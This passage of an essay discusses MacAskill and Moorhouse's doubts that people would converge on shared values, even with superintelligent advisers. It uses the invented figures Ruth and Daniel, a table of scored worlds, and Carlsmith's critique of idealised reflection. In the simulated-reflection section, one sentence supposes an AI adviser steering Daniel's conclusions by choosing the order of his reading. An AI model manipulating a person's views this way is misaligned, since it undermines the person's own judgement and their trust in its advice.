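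They still do not expect most people to reach the correct moral view and act on it. One reason is that people now agree mostly about things that are useful for many purposes. Health and wealth, for example, help people to enjoy themselves and to get whatever else they want. So someone who values only pleasure and someone who values only satisfying preferences can support the same hospitals.

Suppose the first of these people is Ruth and the second is Daniel. Their advisers describe six possible worlds, and Ruth and Daniel agree on exactly what life in each would be like. The scores are invented.

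| World | Ruth's score (pleasure) | Daniel's score (satisfied preferences) |
|---|---|---|
| Today's world | 50 | 50 |
| The same, without common diseases | 60 | 60 |
| The same, without diseases or poverty | 70 | 70 |
| Constant bliss, in which people want almost nothing | 100 | 30 |
| People achieve their ambitions, with much effort and frustration | 60 | 100 |
| People achieve most of their ambitions and enjoy themselves | 85 | 85 |

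While only the first three worlds are possible, Ruth and Daniel rank them identically and might think they have the same values. Once technology makes the next two possible, each prefers a world that the other considers worse than just ending disease and poverty, though neither has changed their values or learned anything false. Daniel would even prefer today's world to Ruth's world of constant bliss, because people in her world have so few preferences left to satisfy.

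The last world shows how they might still agree on what to do. Both prefer it to a world without disease or poverty, so they could settle for it, though neither thinks it is best. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider such compromises more likely than general moral agreement. They suggest, for example, that people who value bliss and people who value wisdom could build a society that is both very happy and very wise. But a compromise would be harder if each side wanted every available resource used in one exact way. One side could also use threats to get more of what it wants.

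Pressure may also explain some of today's moral agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Mormon Church, which defended polygamy until the US government pushed it to stop. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. People who no longer needed one another's approval or trade might have less reason to adopt similar views.

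### How reflection could drive people apart

MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that two people who start in the same place and each walk 10 metres will still be close together, but they may be very far apart if they each walk 100 miles. If their directions differ by one degree, they will be about 17 centimetres apart after 10 metres and about 1.7 miles apart after 100 miles. Humanity has done little moral reflection so far, so on this view people are still near the starting point. Advanced technology could also let people alter their own minds, which would send them in many more directions.

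The comparison explains how reflection could separate people but is not evidence that it would. It assumes that nothing draws the walkers towards the same place. If they were both following a river to the sea, walking further would bring them together however far apart they had started. Parfit thought moral philosophers were converging in a similar way, and described them as climbing the same mountain. The question at issue is whether reflection is more like wandering or following a river.

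People may also not want to follow where reflection leads. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out, not whether it is mistaken. Someone could likewise tell a superintelligent adviser to assume that a religion is true or that nature matters above all else. People already show some of this tendency when they choose between chatbots with different political slants.

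Others might hear the advice and ignore it. Suppose Daniel is buying his wife a birthday present, and his adviser predicts that after countless years of reflection he would no longer think her interests mattered more than a stranger's. He might buy the present anyway. The adviser could explain the arguments that would eventually persuade him, but an argument that takes a much greater mind a million years to appreciate may not persuade Daniel in an afternoon. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

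This objection has less force for people who sincerely want to act ethically, but that description can mean two things. Ruth may want to help the poor because she believes it is right, or she may want to help them and happen to believe it is right. Learning that something else is better would give her a reason to change only in the first case. MacAskill and Moorhouse think most people are closer to the second. They describe people as liking various things and wanting more of them, not as trying to discover what is good.

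### The choices that facts leave open

Their most general argument is that ethics has many "free parameters", questions that facts and logic seem to leave open. Suppose Ruth and Daniel both became utilitarians who wanted to create as much pleasure as possible. They would still have to decide what counts as pleasure, which experiences are best, and what kinds of brain or computer could have them. If they also valued knowledge or beauty, they would have to decide how much of each was worth a given amount of pleasure, and whether the tenth great work of art was worth as much as the first.

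Some of these questions are partly factual. For example, an adviser might find out which brains produce a certain experience most efficiently, but Ruth would have to score the experience herself, as she scored the lives in the dispute over the grant for parents.

A few small differences could then add up to a large one. Suppose a plan for the distant future depends on 20 such choices, and Ruth and Daniel have a 90% chance of agreeing on each, independently of the others. Their chance of agreeing on all 20 is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If a law depends on only two of the choices, their chance of agreeing on both is 81%. They might also agree about the law for different reasons, as they once did about the speed limiters.

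This matters because MacAskill and Moorhouse set a very demanding standard. They ask whether people would agree closely enough to create a future with most of the value it could possibly have, and they assume that only a narrow range of futures would qualify. People could fail that test and still agree on nearly every law they argue about today. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse warns that a future with only a hundred-thousandth of the greatest possible value could still be wildly better than the present. A reader there accepted that the best futures are a narrow target but asked why people should aim for them instead of steadily improving society. Ruth and Daniel's advisers could help them a great deal without getting them to agree on what the best possible future would be.

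### If there are moral truths, and if there are not

MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that widespread agreement is unlikely whether or not moral realism is true. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants, and antirealism is the denial of that view.

If moral realism is true, superintelligent advisers might discover the moral truth and explain it to everyone, which would make people more likely to agree. But MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the truth to seem strange, even alien, and to demand things that people do not want to do. How people would respond depends on how moral beliefs are connected to motivation. Internalists think that sincerely believing an act is wrong necessarily gives a person some motivation to avoid it. On that view, people might avoid learning truths that would motivate them to give up what they enjoy. Externalists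 think someone can believe an act is wrong and not be moved at all, in which case everyone could accept the truth and carry on as before.

Both problems are about motivation, so they matter less for Ruth and Daniel, who want to do what is right. If they were willing to revise any of their views, and their advisers could demonstrate the truth to them, they would have good reason, under realism, to expect agreement. The greater danger for them, as in their dispute over the grant, is that nobody can demonstrate the truth to both of them.

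If antirealism is true, there is no independent moral truth for people to converge on. MacAskill and Moorhouse concentrate on subjectivism, which says that what is good depends on a person's own attitudes. On the simplest version, an outcome is better if the person prefers it, and different people prefer different things. On a more sophisticated version, an outcome is better if the person would prefer it after ideal reflection. Ruth and Daniel would then agree if there were one correct way to reflect and it led everyone to the same values. But a subjectivist already rejects objectively correct values, and so has little reason to believe in one correct way to reflect. If Ruth and Daniel each reflect in the way they prefer, they may disagree about how much to trust their intuitions, how much simplicity matters, and how far to depart from their original views.

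The argument against exact agreement is convincing, but people could still agree about many things under antirealism. Almost everyone dislikes pain and cares about some other people, and reflection would probably not remove all of these attitudes. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that shared human preferences are far too weak to make people choose the same option from an astronomically large number. That is true of choosing the perfect future, but a vote on speed limiters has only two options, so even weak shared preferences could be enough for agreement.

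### The case for convergence

Will MacAskill wrote in a summary of the essay that he had been surprised by how many people expect moral agreement, including people who doubt objective moral truths exist. Some of them think that even a single ruler of the world would have a good chance of creating a nearly ideal future.

Writers on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people discuss how to do the most good, had already given some reasons for this optimism. People often reach moral conclusions that they could have defended to their former selves, which suggests that reflection isn't aimless. They also tend to move towards the views of intelligent people who have thought about a subject for a long time. And if they had to give someone control of the universe, many would care less about that person's present opinions than about whether the person would work hard to find out what is right,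 which makes sense only if they trust reflection to lead somewhere good.

Optimists can draw an analogy with evolution. Birds, bats and insects evolved wings separately because flight presents similar problems to all of them. Perhaps any intelligent social beings who think about how to live together will likewise discover honesty and fairness.

But a thought experiment from the same discussion shows how limited such agreement could be. One society wants as many paperclips as possible, and another wants as many staples as possible. Both would probably forbid theft, because theft makes any society less productive. They would always agree about theft but never about what to make. Ruth and Daniel have the same kind of agreement about health and wealth. Another contributor noted that thoughtful people may tend to agree now because of pressure to conform, in which case isolated societies might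 not agree.

One of the optimists openly guessed at the odds, giving a 45% chance that reflection would lead to a morality that even some aliens would share, a 15% chance that many humans would agree with one another but not with aliens, and a 40% chance that each person would end up with significantly different values. These guesses imply a 60% chance that many humans who try to be moral would agree. MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider the middle possibility the least likely. They reason that if something about morality or experience itself draws people to the same view, it should draw other kinds of minds too, and if nothing does, being human is not enough to make people agree. They recommend acting mainly as if broad agreement is possible because people could then achieve much more, which makes the possibility more important but not more likely.

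### Deciding which reflection counts

The case for convergence assumes that the question of what Daniel would think after ideal reflection has one answer. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts this in *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021). He had been drawn to the view that a person should value whatever an idealised version of them would value, but he could not find a satisfactory way to specify that version.

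Full information does not settle moral disagreement. Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself who has a brain the size of a galaxy and wants to fill the world with tiny machines that reflect light in complex patterns. Galaxy Joe cannot explain why the machines are valuable, except that they are a little like happiness, and he says that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. He might have discovered something precious, or he might have become so alien that his opinion no longer matters to the original Carlsmith.

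The same problem can arise with an ordinary book. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. Daniel, who thinks of himself as an altruist, learns that it would do the same to him. If reading it is part of ideal reflection, he should be an egoist, but if reading it is a kind of brainwashing, he should avoid it. His adviser could predict exactly how the novel would change him but could not determine from the facts alone whether the change would be an improvement.

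The order in which Daniel reads and thinks could also matter. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that people will be able to simulate billions of their own possible reflections, so suppose his adviser runs 1,000 of them with the same books in different orders. If 990 end with Daniel supporting the speed limiters, we could reasonably say that reflection would lead him to support them. If only 500 do, two of his simulated selves picked at random would disagree about half the time, as often as one of them would disagree with Ruth, whichever side she took. An adviser could then influence which side Daniel took by choosing the order of his reading, without telling him anything false.

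Letting Daniel decide how to reflect does not entirely solve this, because he may be unsure or make a mistake. He could ask how he would want to reflect if he had already reflected well, but he would first need to know what reflecting well means. Carlsmith compares this to asking a group that cannot agree on a voting system to choose one by using the best voting system.

Carlsmith does not conclude that reflection is useless. He expects that hardly any plausible version of his idealised self would want to torture cats or spend its life eating bricks, so these versions could agree about a good deal and differ about the rest. But he thinks people have to choose which version to listen to. When a friend was distressed that his own idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self and the process that had produced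 it. Daniel could do the same if his adviser told him that, after a thousand years of reflection, he would agree with Ruth.
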